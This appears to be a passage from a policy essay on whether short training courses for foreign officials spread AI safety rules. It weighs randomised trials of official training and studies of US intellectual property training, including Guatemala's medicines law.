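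Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have nevertheless drafted bills that would require AI providers to assess serious risks, evaluate their systems and report incidents, according to Schwab and colleagues. Outside the EU, no other instruments in their sample would impose all three duties together. South Korea has enacted binding duties, including risk assessment, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that meet two further conditions. Schwab and colleagues say it did so of its own accord. Nobody threatened these countries with tariffs for lacking such rules, and the prospect of American displeasure didn't stop them from drafting them.

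Someone who favors the outside-pressure explanation can point out that none of the four bills has become law. A government gives up little by drafting a strict bill, so pressure might matter only when parliament is about to vote. That is possible, but parliaments also delay or abandon bills for many ordinary reasons. South Korea passed its law, but it is a rich country with a large technology industry, so we can infer little about Malawi from it.

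This objection weakens the pressure explanation more than the selection explanation. A government can want safety rules for its own reasons, such as a scandal, a determined minister or an active data protection authority, and send officials on a course because it already wants those rules. The objection also leaves more room for training to have an effect. Where no powerful state dictates a clause, ministry officials have more say over it, and one of them may have attended a week-long course in Geneva.

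Dates and ministers' explanations could help separate the three claims. If pressure shapes AI rules, clauses should appear or vanish soon after trade talks, whether or not a country sent officials on courses. If competition shapes them, ministers should mention investors and neighbours' laws when they explain why they softened a bill. If selection explains the link between courses and laws, the clause should already be in a draft written before the official applied for a course.

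## Whether short courses change officials' beliefs and decisions

Randomised trials can show how a course affected the officials who took it, while dated drafts can show only that a clause came after the course. Researchers assign the training by lot, so officials who already wanted rules end up in the trained and untrained groups in roughly equal numbers. Economists and political scientists have run such trials with mayors, civil servants and local politicians, and one trial tested a workshop on AI.

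The three views predict different results. If officials learn, those who attended should afterwards differ in beliefs and actions from those who lost the draw. If only outside pressure and prior choice matter, the two groups should act alike. Officials who copy what looks proper might act differently without changing their minds about what the policy achieves, so it helps to measure beliefs and actions separately.

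### A 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors

The largest trial took place in Brasília in October and November 2016, at a training convention for mayors about to start a four-year term. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 of the mayors who attended. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to an extra session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 were not invited but could attend everything else.

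A local instructor spoke for 30 minutes, took questions for 15 and gave out a printed brief. She advised towns to send taxpayers reminder letters, which several randomised trials had already shown to work. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10 percent, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20 percent.

Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81 percent of them. About 32 percent of the towns in the comparison group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points. Because only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, the invitation raised the use of reminders by about four points.

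The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to an effect of about 21 points. But other findings support it. The results were similar when the researchers analysed mayors and tax officials separately, and the session had no effect on another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying. The tax officials also came to think better of reminder letters, although only the mayors had been invited. This suggests that what one person learns on a course can reach the colleagues who do the work.

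Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well. If so, the mayors were trusting a respected organisation, which is closer to emulation than to learning. The National Confederation of Municipalities, which held the convention, already trained mayors and represented their interests in the capital. The session was also presented as the work of researchers from Harvard and Columbia.

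A companion experiment measured the beliefs of 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. Each one estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. Most then saw the result of a real study and estimated again. On average they moved a little over a third of the way towards the study's result. An official who expected a gain of 0.5 standard deviations and read about a study that found 0.1 would have ended up at about 0.35.

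Officials varied a lot around the average. About 28 percent didn't change their answers, and 15 percent moved in the wrong direction. Some of this was probably due to rounding, since the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1. The researchers found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed what they already thought.

Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials gave more weight to larger studies, though not as much more as statistical theory recommends. The officials gave studies from the United States about the same weight as studies from Jamaica and Colombia. A Brazilian mayor may have good reasons to trust an American study, and Hjort and colleagues don't judge whether equal weight was right. But if Malawian officials treat evidence from Brussels the same way, they may need a tutor's help to compare conditions there with those at home, as Rose advises, and to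 discount the evidence accordingly.

The Brazilian trial gives a rough check on the assumption, in the worked example of the Geneva course, that half of trainees change their minds about what the law should require. About 68 percent of the comparison towns weren't sending reminders, so a ten-point rise means that roughly 15 percent of the attending mayors who could have changed their policy did so. Replacing the invented 0.50 with 0.15 lowers the yield from one enforced rule for every six courses to about one for every 20. The 0.15 figure may be too low, because some mayors may have been convinced but lacked the staff to send the letters.

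### Econometrics for new officials in Pakistan

The mayors were given a conclusion, but in Pakistan researchers tried to teach officials to judge evidence for themselves, which is closer to the general competence that AI course organisers hope to build. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) studied about 200 trainees at an elite government academy. The paper calls them deputy ministers, but they were civil servants who had just entered service through an exam that admits about 200 of 15,000 candidates a year.

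Each trainee said whether they preferred a textbook on econometrics, the statistics of cause and effect, or a self-help book, and a lottery then decided which one they got. The researchers accounted for these preferences so that differences in trainees' interest in statistics wouldn't skew the comparison. Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the assigned book and one applying it to their job. Four months after the books were assigned, each group attended an online workshop with a lecture by its book's author, presentations by the best essay writers and a discussion.

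The econometrics group rated quantitative evidence about one point higher on a five-point scale before the workshop, and about 1.5 points higher after it. Their opinion of qualitative evidence didn't change. They also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's own tests in research methods and public policy, which the researchers hadn't requested.

About six months after assigning the books, the researchers asked trainees to choose between a deworming campaign and new computer labs for the schools of Kuchlak, a small town in Balochistan. The instructions recommended the labs. The trainees then read a summary of a randomised trial that had followed dewormed children for 20 years and found 13 percent higher hourly earnings. The share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent among those trained in econometrics but did not rise in the self-help group.

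These effects are large, but the trainees made their choice as an exercise, although officials of similar rank faced the same decision at the time. The test also suited the training, because the trainees had spent months learning to trust randomised trials and then read about one. They had strong reasons to study, since the workshop counted for 5 percent of their graduation requirements and results at the academy influence postings. A mid-career official on a course in Geneva has less reason to study.

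The two trials also differ on whether officials need training before they respond to research. In Brazil they responded without it, while in Pakistan only the trained group did. If the Brazilian result is the better guide, a course mainly needs to show officials good evidence, but if the Pakistani one is, officials may first have to learn what good evidence looks like, and a five-day course on AI governance has little time for that. The recommendation of computer labs may explain part of the difference, since it gave untrained officials an easy reason to ignore the study.

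### An AI workshop and a fairness message

The same team also ran the closest known test of an AI course. In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned senior Pakistani civil servants to workshops on AI. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to allocate more funding to digitisation. The researchers also randomly assigned some officials to a session of what they call AI fairness activism, which reduced both the willingness and the funding.

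Citizens using an online platform for dealing with the government also gave better ratings to the efforts of officials who had taken the AI training, especially in land disputes. The fairness message lowered those ratings.

The trial provides direct evidence that a short course on AI can change what officials want and how they spend money, but it did not measure effects on laws or regulations. It also somewhat supports the view that a course's content matters more than the general competence it builds. The basic AI training encouraged officials to use the technology, and the fairness material made them more cautious about it. If officials could turn a general understanding of AI to any purpose, as the competence argument holds, the message that came with the training should have mattered less. An official who wants more AI after the science ministry's lectures in Shanghai would fit this pattern,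 as would one who worries about bias after training in Geneva.

The result concerns fairness, which is a responsible-AI norm, and lower spending on digitisation, which is different from a rule on testing. It is not a finding about safety norms. A ministry worried about bias could delay a chatbot and still have no view on the dangerous abilities of the model behind it.

*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), a plan the team registered before the work began, comes closer to the topic of safety. It proposed dividing 300 deputy ministers into three groups: one would hear about the benefits of AI for policy, one about its potential harms and dangers, and one would get no training. This was probably an early design for the same trial. It listed "actual policy decisions" as a main outcome without specifying which ones, so the team may have chosen digitisation spending as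 an outcome later. With 100 officials in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and a course could easily have a smaller effect that still matters.

Training can also shift values, as the socialization account requires. In a third Pakistani trial, *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) found that teaching junior officials about the usefulness of empathy raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their own blood type. A trained official in Malawi may likewise need a specific request she can meet, such as a colleague asking her to comment on a draft clause, before a week of training in Geneva affects her work.

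### Trainees who choose to come

Most people on AI courses applied for their places, whereas the Pakistani trainees had to attend. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) reports a newer trial with volunteers, in which 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom accepted invitations to online courses. They could choose the date but not the subject. The researchers randomly assigned them to a two-hour course on using evidence, adapted from European Commission materials, or one of the same length on organising citizens' assemblies. Because everyone had volunteered and everyone got a course, any difference between the groups had to come from what the course taught.

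The evidence course improved statistical literacy and made politicians willing to pay more for evidence, but political incentives still affected how they used it. A councillor who can read a study may set it aside when voters dislike the result. The researchers registered the trial in July 2026, a year and a half after it ended, so the registration can't show which outcomes they chose in advance.

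An earlier conference summary, Pereira and Zelizer's *Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, reports that the course made politicians more interested in working with academics, but also more aware of how hard it is to find one to work with. Seven months later, the researchers sent participants an invitation, apparently unrelated to the course, to join a platform that connects policymakers with researchers. This is an easy way to test whether interest has lasted, and ITU could copy it by inviting former trainees and unsuccessful applicants to comment on a draft technical standard.

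### Back in the office

Ghana's civil service offers a better test of what happens when trainees return to work. Its officials take a two-week course at a government training centre every three to five years, and almost all attend because they need the course to qualify for a promotion interview. In *Training for Productivity*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017) planned to replace the old sessions on productivity and teamwork with three new two-hour sessions in half of the courses, chosen at random. About 700 officials were due to attend that year. The comparison group still received the old sessions, which senior officials had criticised as too abstract, so the trial compared practical with theoretical training, rather than training with no training.

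The researchers also planned to bring about 100 trainees back for another day, each with their whole division, which had 11 members on average. They expected new ideas to be more likely to last if everyone in the division had heard them together.

Azulai, Rasul and colleagues, in *Can training improve organisational culture?*, reported that the new sessions improved organisational culture and performance 6 to 18 months later when officials trained as individuals, but had no effect when whole divisions trained together. A later paper by members of the same team, *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies* (Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, 2025), explains why. The sessions taught officials to break problems into small pieces and raise simple solutions with colleagues. Officials trained individually did this when they returned, and administrative processes improved. Divisions trained together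 drew up plans that reflected their existing hierarchy, in which junior staff feel unable to suggest anything. Their plans called for expensive changes to the whole civil service, which no division could make by itself.

The Ghanaian result gives reason to doubt that three trainees from one ministry would have more influence together than separately, especially if one of them is the others' boss. But it may not apply to three colleagues who spend a week abroad with officials from 30 countries, because the Ghanaian training brought a full division together for a day in Accra. A ministry could keep some of the advantage of a group by sending three people of similar rank from different departments.

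Employers also influence how much officials take in. *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018) compared officials' estimates with objective data and found that 49 percent were wrong by at least half of the true figure. Briefings reduced the errors by a quarter of a standard deviation, but the effect depended on the incentives in the official's organisation. The World Bank's evaluators, who did not run an experiment, had reached a similar conclusion about weak incentives to use training.

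### What these officials could decide for themselves

Like the courses in these trials, foreign AI courses are short, take busy officials away from their desks, and cover subjects on which many participants have few settled opinions, but they differ in what trainees can do afterward.

| Training | What the trainee could do afterwards | Who had to agree | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
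| Brazil, Hjort and colleagues | Send reminders to taxpayers | The mayor, who was the trainee | Several randomised trials |
| Pakistan, econometrics, Mehmood and colleagues | Choose a school programme in an exercise | Nobody | A 20-year trial |
| Ghana, Azulai and colleagues | Suggest small improvements at work | Colleagues and the head of division | Visible in the office within months |
| ITU, Geneva | Put a clause on AI into a law | The minister, cabinet and parliament | Very little |

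Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to implement and not obviously controversial, which they say made a policy change more likely. An AI law has none of these advantages, since a testing duty needs staff, may irritate foreign suppliers and might conflict with a trade agreement. Brazilian mayors also have a lot of power over their towns' policies, while the official in Lilongwe has to persuade a chain of people who didn't attend the course. The 10-point effect in Brazil is therefore probably an upper limit on what 45 minutes could do for her.

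For some decisions, the comparison is much closer. An official who buys software for a health ministry can add a line to a contract requiring the supplier to report serious incidents within 15 days. This costs little and needs no act of parliament, and she may be able to do it herself. The trials give more reason to expect a short course to produce this kind of change than a change in the law. If courses for people who buy AI systems, such as the African Development Bank's, taught a safety norm, they might therefore spread it faster than courses for people who draft bills.

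The trials are also a poor guide to the effects of longer courses. A 40-hour course in Geneva leaves far more time for argument than a 45-minute session in Brasília, and trainees go home with contacts they can write to. None of the trials measured how such contacts affect policy. A foreign instructor could also be more or less persuasive than the local one used in Brazil, where the researchers deliberately kept foreign colleagues out of the room. Officials might pay more attention to a tutor from Brussels, or they might suspect her of promoting European rules.

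### Effects that sponsors didn't intend

A course can change officials in ways its funder did not want. A donor that funded AI training in Pakistan to speed up digital services would have lost some of the gain by adding a session on fairness, but a donor concerned about bias might have welcomed the same result.

Cross-country studies show that foreign training can advance a sponsor's aims or undermine them. Carol Atkinson's *Does Soft Power Matter?* (2010) examined exchange programmes that the United States hosted between 1980 and 2006, and concluded that they can help spread liberal values and practices to authoritarian states. American officials wanted US training of foreign military officers to encourage respect for civilian control. Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley's *When Human Capital Threatens the Capitol* (2017), which used data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009, found that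 this training raised the probability of a military coup. Savage and Caverley argued that a government that fears its generals can divert some kinds of aid to protect itself, but that officers keep the skills they acquire.

Neither study could assign training at random, so selection may account for part of both results. Washington might, for instance, have trained more officers in countries whose politics were already unstable. Still, Savage and Caverley proposed that training strengthens the trained organisation relative to others in the same country, which doesn't depend on what the tutors said about democracy.

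AI courses could have a milder version of this effect. If every seat goes to the technology ministry, it will have the only people who can discuss AI confidently in cabinet, and it may win control of the bill. Technology ministries often also have the job of attracting investors, so a course on responsible AI might strengthen the department least inclined to regulate, while the data protection authority, which sent nobody, loses the argument. Organisers could reduce the risk by giving some seats to regulators and parliamentary staff.

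### What providers count

The World Bank's evaluators used a scale that starts with whether participants liked a course. AI course providers mostly publish figures for an even earlier step, the number of people they plan to reach. Apolitical launched its Government AI Campus in July 2023, with support from Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation, to prepare one million public servants for AI (Apolitical 2025). UNU-EGOV, the United Nations University's unit for digital government, plans with Pakistan's digital authority to train over a million of the country's civil servants by 2028.

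Other providers describe demand and activity. *Empowering Policymakers*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a pilot workshop for Southeast Asian leaders run with the Asia Foundation and quotes HAI's policy programme manager on a "real thirst" for such programmes. The comments from Nairobi participants that the Joint SDG Fund published are evidence of satisfaction. ITU grades its trainees, so it has data on learning. A passing grade shows that an official can produce a roadmap, but not whether anyone in her ministry read it.

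Follow-up surveys would be an improvement, but they can badly overstate a course's effect. If the Brazilian researchers had phoned only the mayors who attended, they would have found about 42 percent of them sending reminders, but roughly three-quarters of those towns would have done so anyway. The World Bank evaluators relied on surveys and fieldwork, which are open to the same error. Former trainees may credit a course with things they would have done without it, particularly if they hope for another invitation.

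No known provider of AI courses has published a comparison between its trainees and similar officials who didn't attend. Such a comparison wouldn't be expensive. When a course has more qualified applicants than seats, the organiser can fill the seats by lottery and contact both those admitted and those who missed out a year later. UNU-EGOV's agreement with Pakistan already includes pilots to test engagement and measurement, and researchers have shown that Pakistan's civil service will cooperate with randomised training.

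Such a trial could measure what officials believe and do, but there are too few countries to measure a course's effect on laws well. Suppose 150 governments applied for a course, 75 won a place, and 30 percent of those without a place passed an AI law within three years. The trial could reliably detect an effect only if the course raised that share to a little over 50 percent. An effect of ten percentage points, like the one Hjort and colleagues found in Brazil, would probably go undetected. They only just detected theirs with 1,818 towns.

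Providers could learn more by measuring outcomes that come between training and legislation. They could ask trainees and unsuccessful applicants to mark up the same draft clause, and have the results scored by someone who doesn't know who took the course. They could also count how many people in each group had joined a drafting committee, written to a foreign regulator or added a reporting duty to a contract. Comparing 30 trainees with 30 unsuccessful applicants would reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Combining the Geneva, Delhi and São Paulo versions of the ITU course would lower that threshold to about 0.4 if each had 30 trainees and 30 unsuccessful applicants.

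## Whether training reaches the text of laws: intellectual property

There are too few countries to detect a course's effect on laws through a lottery, so researchers have to study past training. Intellectual property law, which covers patents, copyright, trademarks and related rights, is a useful case because the United States has trained thousands of foreign officials in it. Morin and Gold compared that training with the laws the officials' governments passed.

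Intellectual property also has a clear baseline in TRIPs, the World Trade Organization agreement that sets a minimum level of protection for members. Many developing countries have gone further. Honduras protects copyright for 75 years where TRIPs requires 50, Cambodia made it a crime to distribute tools that defeat copy protection, and Vietnam allows patents on new uses of old medicines. All three rules match American law and mostly benefit foreign rights holders, so it is puzzling that these governments adopted them.

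### What Morin and Gold measured

Morin and Gold scored each of 121 countries from 0 to 9 for every year from 1995 to 2008. A country scores higher the more US-style rules it has beyond those that TRIPs requires. They left out rules such as the 20-year patent term because TRIPs had made them compulsory, so having them was no longer a sign that a country was following the United States.

*Having Faith in IP* (Morin, Daley and Gold, 2011) covers 49 countries using an earlier version of the index, with eight yes-or-no items worth one point each. Three items concern domestic law: whether inventors can patent plants, whether copyright lasts at least 70 years after the author's death, and whether the law bans spreading tools that bypass locks on copyrighted works. The other five each record whether the country has ratified a particular treaty, on subjects such as plant breeders' rights and satellite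 signals. An official who has just taken a patent course might well draft a clause on plants, but ratifying a treaty usually requires action by the foreign ministry and parliament.

The training variable is a running total of events since 1995 run by the US government or by private organisations working with it. Morin and Gold use it as a measure of socialization. They also use the number of a country's nationals studying in the United States, on the theory that students absorb American ideas about property and bring them home. The US patent office's academy alone trained more than 4,100 foreign officials in 2008, with the aim of exposing them "to a US model of protecting and enforcing intellectual property rights". The table shows the other variables, which represent rival explanations.

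| Variable | What it stands for | Change in the index | Variation within countries that it alone explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade agreement in force | Treaty bargain | +1.95 | 4.19% |
| Income per person | Domestic economy | +0.15 per $1,000 | 3.71% |
| Nationals studying in the US | Socialization | +0.44 per unit | 3.27% |
| US training events since 1995 | Socialization | +0.012 per event | 2.75% |
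| Highest score among other countries in the region | Competition | +0.22 per point | 2.54% |
| US review of the country's duty-free access | Coercion | −0.39, not significant | 0.43% |
| Place on the US priority watch list, which carries a risk of sanctions | Coercion | +0.31, not significant | 0.33% |

Guatemala and Zambia differ in language, legal tradition, trade and much else, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Morin and Gold therefore used country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself in other years. For Guatemala, the question is whether its score was higher in years when it had accumulated more training, after allowing for changes in the other variables. This method removes the influence of anything about Guatemala that stayed constant from 1995 to 2008, but not of anything that changed, such as the arrival of a minister eager for foreign investment,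 unless one of the seven variables captures it.

### Working the numbers

Each training event is associated with a rise of 0.012 points, or one point for about every 83 events. A US trade agreement is associated with as large a rise as 162 events. The average country in the 49-country sample had taken part in 64 events by 2008, or about five a year. At that pace, a one-point rise would take about 17 years of training.

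If this average country also signed a US trade agreement, while its income per person rose by $1,000 and the best score in its region rose by three points, the model would predict a gain of 0.77 from training, 1.95 from the agreement, 0.15 from income and 0.66 from competition, or about 3.5 points in total. More than half of that gain comes from the agreement.

Training's true share could be much larger than the 2.75 percent in the last column. The whole model explains 53 percent of the variation within countries, but the seven separate shares add up to only 17 percent. The other 36 points reflect variables that rose and fell together. No statistic can divide those points among the variables, and some may belong to training. Training's share could also be smaller than 2.75 percent if the model leaves out something that explains part of its apparent effect.

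### Whether training caused the change

The most serious problem is that the training variable is a running total, so it can never fall, and the index was rising in the same years. In the 49-country sample, the average index score rose from 0.61 in 1995 to 2.82 in 2008, while the average running total of training events rose from 0 to 64. The correlation between the two sets of yearly averages is 0.98. The correlation between the average score and the calendar year is 0.99, so the year predicts the average score slightly better than training does.

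Economists usually deal with this by adding year effects, a separate adjustment for each year that absorbs whatever affected all countries at once. Morin and Gold's main model doesn't have them. Its F-statistic, which tests all the variables together, has seven degrees of freedom, one for each variable in the table, and year effects would add more. The regional score and income also tended to rise, so they absorb some of the common trend, but perhaps not all of it.

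TRIPs gave most developing countries until 2000 to comply, and *How compliant are developing countries with their TRIPS obligations?* (Hamdan-Livramento, 2009) found that almost all of the 53 countries in its sample used the extra time. Many governments were therefore rewriting their patent and copyright laws in the same few years. The index excludes what TRIPs required, but a ministry that is already amending its patent law to comply can easily add other clauses.

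If training works by influencing drafts, its effect should have been clearest in those years. Morin and Gold ran a separate model for 1998 to 2000, in which the highest score in the region was by far the strongest influence. This suggests that governments were watching their neighbours. The estimate for training was 0.016 per event, slightly higher than in the full period, but it was not statistically significant. Three years is a short time to see a country change, so this result is too imprecise to count as evidence that training failed.

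The number of training events a country received also partly reflects US interest in its laws. In another of Morin and Gold's models, a country with a US trade agreement had about 22 more training events than it would have had without one, and a country on the priority watch list had about 15 more. Oxfam's 2002 briefing *US bullying on drug patents* described technical assistance, trade agreements and the threat of sanctions as three tools of the same policy.

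The main model controls for trade agreements only once they are in force, but governments often change their laws earlier to look like good partners. The Dominican Republic strengthened its protection when it was struggling to join the Central American trade talks, and Taiwan copied some US standards in the hope of starting talks. Suppose a country negotiates for three years, hosts 30 American training events and adopts two US-style rules before the agreement takes effect. Because the treaty variable stays at zero throughout, the model would attribute both rules to training, even though the ministry adopted them to win a trade deal.

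The earlier study, by Morin, Daley and Gold, gives some idea of how much such confounding can matter. When they looked at training alone, each event was associated with a gain of 0.023 points. Adding foreign investment, study in the United States, income, watch-listing and trade agreements reduced the figure to 0.008. These factors accounted for about two-thirds of the apparent effect, and factors they couldn't measure might account for more. For example, five of the 49 countries (Poland, Hungary, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Romania) had joined the European Union by 2008. The EU requires its members to protect copyright for 70 years after the author's death, so these countries would have gained that point without any American training.

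There are also reasons to think that training had some effect. It is positively associated with the index both before and after 2000, and the later estimate is larger (0.016 per event, against 0.009). The threats, meanwhile, became less effective after 2000. The watch list no longer had a significant effect, and countries under review for losing trade preferences moved away from US rules. If the training total were only a stand-in for threats, its association with the index should have weakened too. The total also counts a one-day seminar the same as a three-week course, and this noise would normally make a real effect look smaller.

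The 0.012 estimate probably overstates the effect of an event, but nobody can say by how much. *Does intellectual property lead to economic growth?* (Gold, Morin and Shadeed, 2019) introduced a newer index for 124 countries up to 2011, which researchers can download from Chaire de recherche du Canada en ÉPI's *Domestic IP Index* page. Someone could check the estimate fairly easily by combining this index with the training records, adding year effects and seeing how much of the effect remains.

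### Guatemala's medicines law

Neither index measures whether anyone obeys the rules, as Morin and Gold acknowledge. Guatemala's history shows why this matters. It also shows how long a rule lasts once it is in the law, which a yearly score can hide.

Guatemala rewrote its patent law in 2000. According to Oxfam, as cited by Morin and Gold, Guatemala's Congress went beyond the TRIPs minimum, guided by US-funded legal advisers. The reform included data protection, which for some years stops generic drug makers from relying on the original company's trial results to get approval. This can keep cheap medicines off the market even where there is no patent. The USTR, the US government's trade office, praised the reforms but reported that piracy rates remained high.

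In December 2002, Congress removed data protection and suspended the processing of drug patents until 2005, according to USTR's *Foreign Trade Barriers*. Data protection must have returned, because Congress removed it again in November 2004. Health groups supported the second removal, with backing from UNICEF and the Pan-American Health Organization, and it passed by an overwhelming majority, according to Oxfam America's *Oxfam Decries US Pressure on Guatemala to Repeal Medicines Law*.

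By then Guatemala had signed CAFTA, a trade agreement linking the United States with Central America, and risked losing it. A US congressional committee had made clear that it wouldn't schedule hearings on the agreement if any signatory adopted measures that conflicted with it, according to a diplomatic cable in KEI's *From Wikileaks, a US government cable on its involvement to shape Guatemala*. Guatemala repealed the new law and ratified CAFTA shortly afterwards. In November 2005 the American trade office went further and listed Guatemalan intellectual property laws that still had to change, according to IATP (2019), an American research and campaign group.

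American advice may well have put data protection into the law in 2000, but it didn't stop legislators from removing the rule twice. At least the second time, the rule came back only after a threat to a trade agreement. The advisers probably also helped with drafting, which influences a text more directly than a week of teaching does. An official who returned from a short course wanting the same clause would have less control over the draft and would be no better able to stop a later parliament from removing it.

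The case also shows how hard it is to score laws. The 2011 index has eight items, and data protection, the rule that Guatemala fought over for five years, isn't one of them. The index does include plant patents, and Morin and Gold cite Guatemala as a country that allows them, but *Are Developing Countries Converging on Intellectual Property Rights?* repeats a World Bank statement from 2006 that no developing country recognises them. Both could be right if Guatemala's law permits patents that its office hadn't granted, or if the law changed later. Still, whether Guatemala gets a point for plant patents would depend on which source a researcher used.

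### One text for many countries in francophone Africa

Morin and Gold also point to case studies of West Africa, Nigeria, Thailand and the Philippines, in which training and similar help appear to have strengthened intellectual property law. In *The Implementation Game* (2009), one of their main sources, Carolyn Deere found that many of the poorest WTO members "opted for some of the world's highest IP standards" and made little use of the exceptions that TRIPs allowed them. Those exceptions might have kept down the price of medicines, seeds and textbooks.

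In French-speaking Africa, more than a dozen countries share one intellectual property office, OAPI, and a single regional agreement serves as their patent law. A trainer who convinces a few people in that office can affect the law from Senegal to Cameroon, whereas in East Africa she would have to convince a ministry in each country.

If OAPI's members all adopt the same rule in the same year, the regression can count that one decision as a dozen separate pieces of evidence that training works. The same could happen with AI if countries adopt a common text from the African Union or a regional economic bloc.

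A regional law can also suit its member countries badly. In 2019, Mohamed Coulibaly and Robert Ali Brac de la Perrière reviewed ten years of francophone Africa's rules on plant breeders' rights and called the system "dysfunctional" in their title. The organisation that published the review, APBREBES, campaigns on plant breeding and is not neutral. Still, a small ministry that inherits a regional law may have had little part in writing it and may lack the staff to apply it.

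### What trained officials came to believe

Socialization is supposed to work by changing beliefs, but there is little direct evidence of this. Morin, Daley and Gold attribute the gap to the confidentiality of most training sessions, which keeps researchers from watching them, and to the limits of interviews. Interviews don't help much because trainers and trainees may both be unaware that any belief has passed between them. If a trainer thinks American rules are right for Guatemala and the trainee has come to agree, both will deny that the trainer pushed those rules.

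This explanation is plausible but a little too convenient, since even a trainee's denial fits it. Researchers can test for influence that trainees don't recognize by asking them about the policy itself before and after the course, as Hjort and colleagues did with Brazilian officials, and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't attend. No such study of American intellectual property training appears to exist.

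The nearest evidence is Morin's survey of 1,679 people who worked on intellectual property. *Survey On IP* (Saez, 2012) reported the preliminary finding that professionals from developing countries who had studied in Europe or the United States favoured weaker protection than colleagues who had studied at home. The effect was stronger among those who had spent more years at a foreign university. But the survey included few officials from developing countries, and Morin said the finding needed confirmation.

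If this is right, it is hard to reconcile with Morin and Gold's model, in which having more students in the United States goes with stricter laws. One explanation is that universities and government courses teach different things. The survey found that academics were more sceptical of strong protection than every other professional group except campaigners, so a student who spends two years with them may come home sceptical too. A course run by a patent office is unlikely to give much time to the case against patents. Another explanation is that the number of students may reflect a country's business ties with the United States, since many of them study engineering or business and are unlikely to deal with patent law. *Mapping Prevailing Ideas on Intellectual Property* (Morin 2018) also examined whether respondents had taken part in capacity-building programmes, but Saez's report gives results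 only for university education.

Officials in the survey said they found numbers most persuasive, although very few had any training in economics. Morin found this disturbing because he thought many of the figures in circulation were junk. The officials also gave more weight to someone with first-hand experience than to a neutral source. A safety tutor on an AI course who has handled an incident may therefore be more convincing than a professor, and so may a company lobbyist with a precise but invented forecast of jobs lost to regulation.

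Beliefs may also change after the law does. Morin and Gold suggest that officials who must live with an unwelcome rule tend to persuade themselves that it is less harmful than they feared. Jordan, Morocco, Mexico and other US trade partners, which had no reputation for strict protection, later helped negotiate an international agreement against counterfeiting. Morin and Gold take this as a sign that the countries' elites had come to believe in the rules. These governments might also have joined to please Washington, though they already had free access to the US market.

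### How much of this applies to AI

Morin and Gold chose intellectual property because the countries providing the training and those receiving it had different interests. In 2011 the United States earned more than 84 billion dollars net in royalties and licence fees from other countries, while poorer countries generally gain from weaker protection that keeps medicines and software cheap. Gold and colleagues describe the evidence on economic effects as ambiguous, so stronger protection may not hurt every poorer country. Still, a trade minister in Guatemala had good reason to be suspicious of an American course on patents.

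Rich and poor countries may share an interest in AI safety. If a model helps someone spread a disease, people in both Malawi and the United States could fall ill. A Malawian official who learns how to report an incident gives up little, and her country may receive useful warnings in return. Morin and Gold expect learning to matter more when a government doesn't see the foreign rule as a threat. On this reasoning, a safety course should meet less resistance than a patent course did, and each training event might achieve more.

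However, the interests don't always coincide. Malawi would pay the inspectors, while much of the benefit would go to other countries. A rule that limits which models developers can release openly would protect other countries too, but could take a free model away from a Malawian start-up. A course that presents every safety rule as good for everyone could repeat the patent trainers' mistake.

Intellectual property training also had a powerful sponsor with a financial motive. In 2008 the American academy trained more officials in intellectual property alone than China has pledged to train in AI over four years. No industry stands to earn billions from an AI incident-reporting law in Malawi, so AI safety training is unlikely to reach that scale unless governments or foundations pay for it.

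Another difference is that American officials backed up the patent courses with trade policy. Controlling for trade agreements in a regression doesn't show what training would have done without them, because countries with no agreement could still hope for one or fear the watch list. An AI safety course would have to work more or less by itself, since no trade partner is pressing for the rules it teaches.

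With those reservations, the estimate can be compared with the invented chain for the Geneva course. If one official from each of 30 countries attends, that counts as one event in each country, and 30 × 0.012 is 0.36 points, or about a third of a rule. The invented chain gave 0.32 enacted rules, before enforcement. The match is a coincidence, and neither number is reliable. Patent trainers also spent the whole course on patents, whereas safety takes up about a tenth of the Geneva week. If the effect is proportional to time, the estimate falls to 0.036 points, or about one safety rule for every 28 courses.

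The patent trainers' influence also depended on whether officials heard the case for weaker protection. In the abstract of *The Diffusion of Intellectual Property Norms*, Morin concluded that the network making that case was still marginal in several developing countries, which left the practitioners room to influence officials. Morin, Daley and Gold wanted recipient countries to demand transparent, neutral training and to hold public debates where local firms and others could question it. An official in Malawi who takes a single AI course may also hear only one side.

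Researchers could build a similar index for AI rules now, while there are few enough to read. Its yes-or-no items could include a duty to test general-purpose models before release, a deadline for reporting serious incidents and a named authority to receive the reports. Researchers would need to record each course a country's officials attended, who paid for it and how many days it lasted, because providers may not keep those lists for 14 years. They would also need to score drafts, not only laws. Otherwise Nigeria, with four AI bills before its House of Representatives, would get the same score as a country that had never discussed AI.

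## Whether trained regulators enforce the law: competition agencies

Morin and Gold counted the rules that governments adopted, but their index didn't measure whether anyone applied them. Enforcement is easier to measure in competition law, which bans cartels (rival firms agreeing to fix prices or divide up customers), harmful mergers, and abuse of a dominant market position. Such a law has little effect until an agency investigates someone, and agencies can count the cases they open and the fines they collect.

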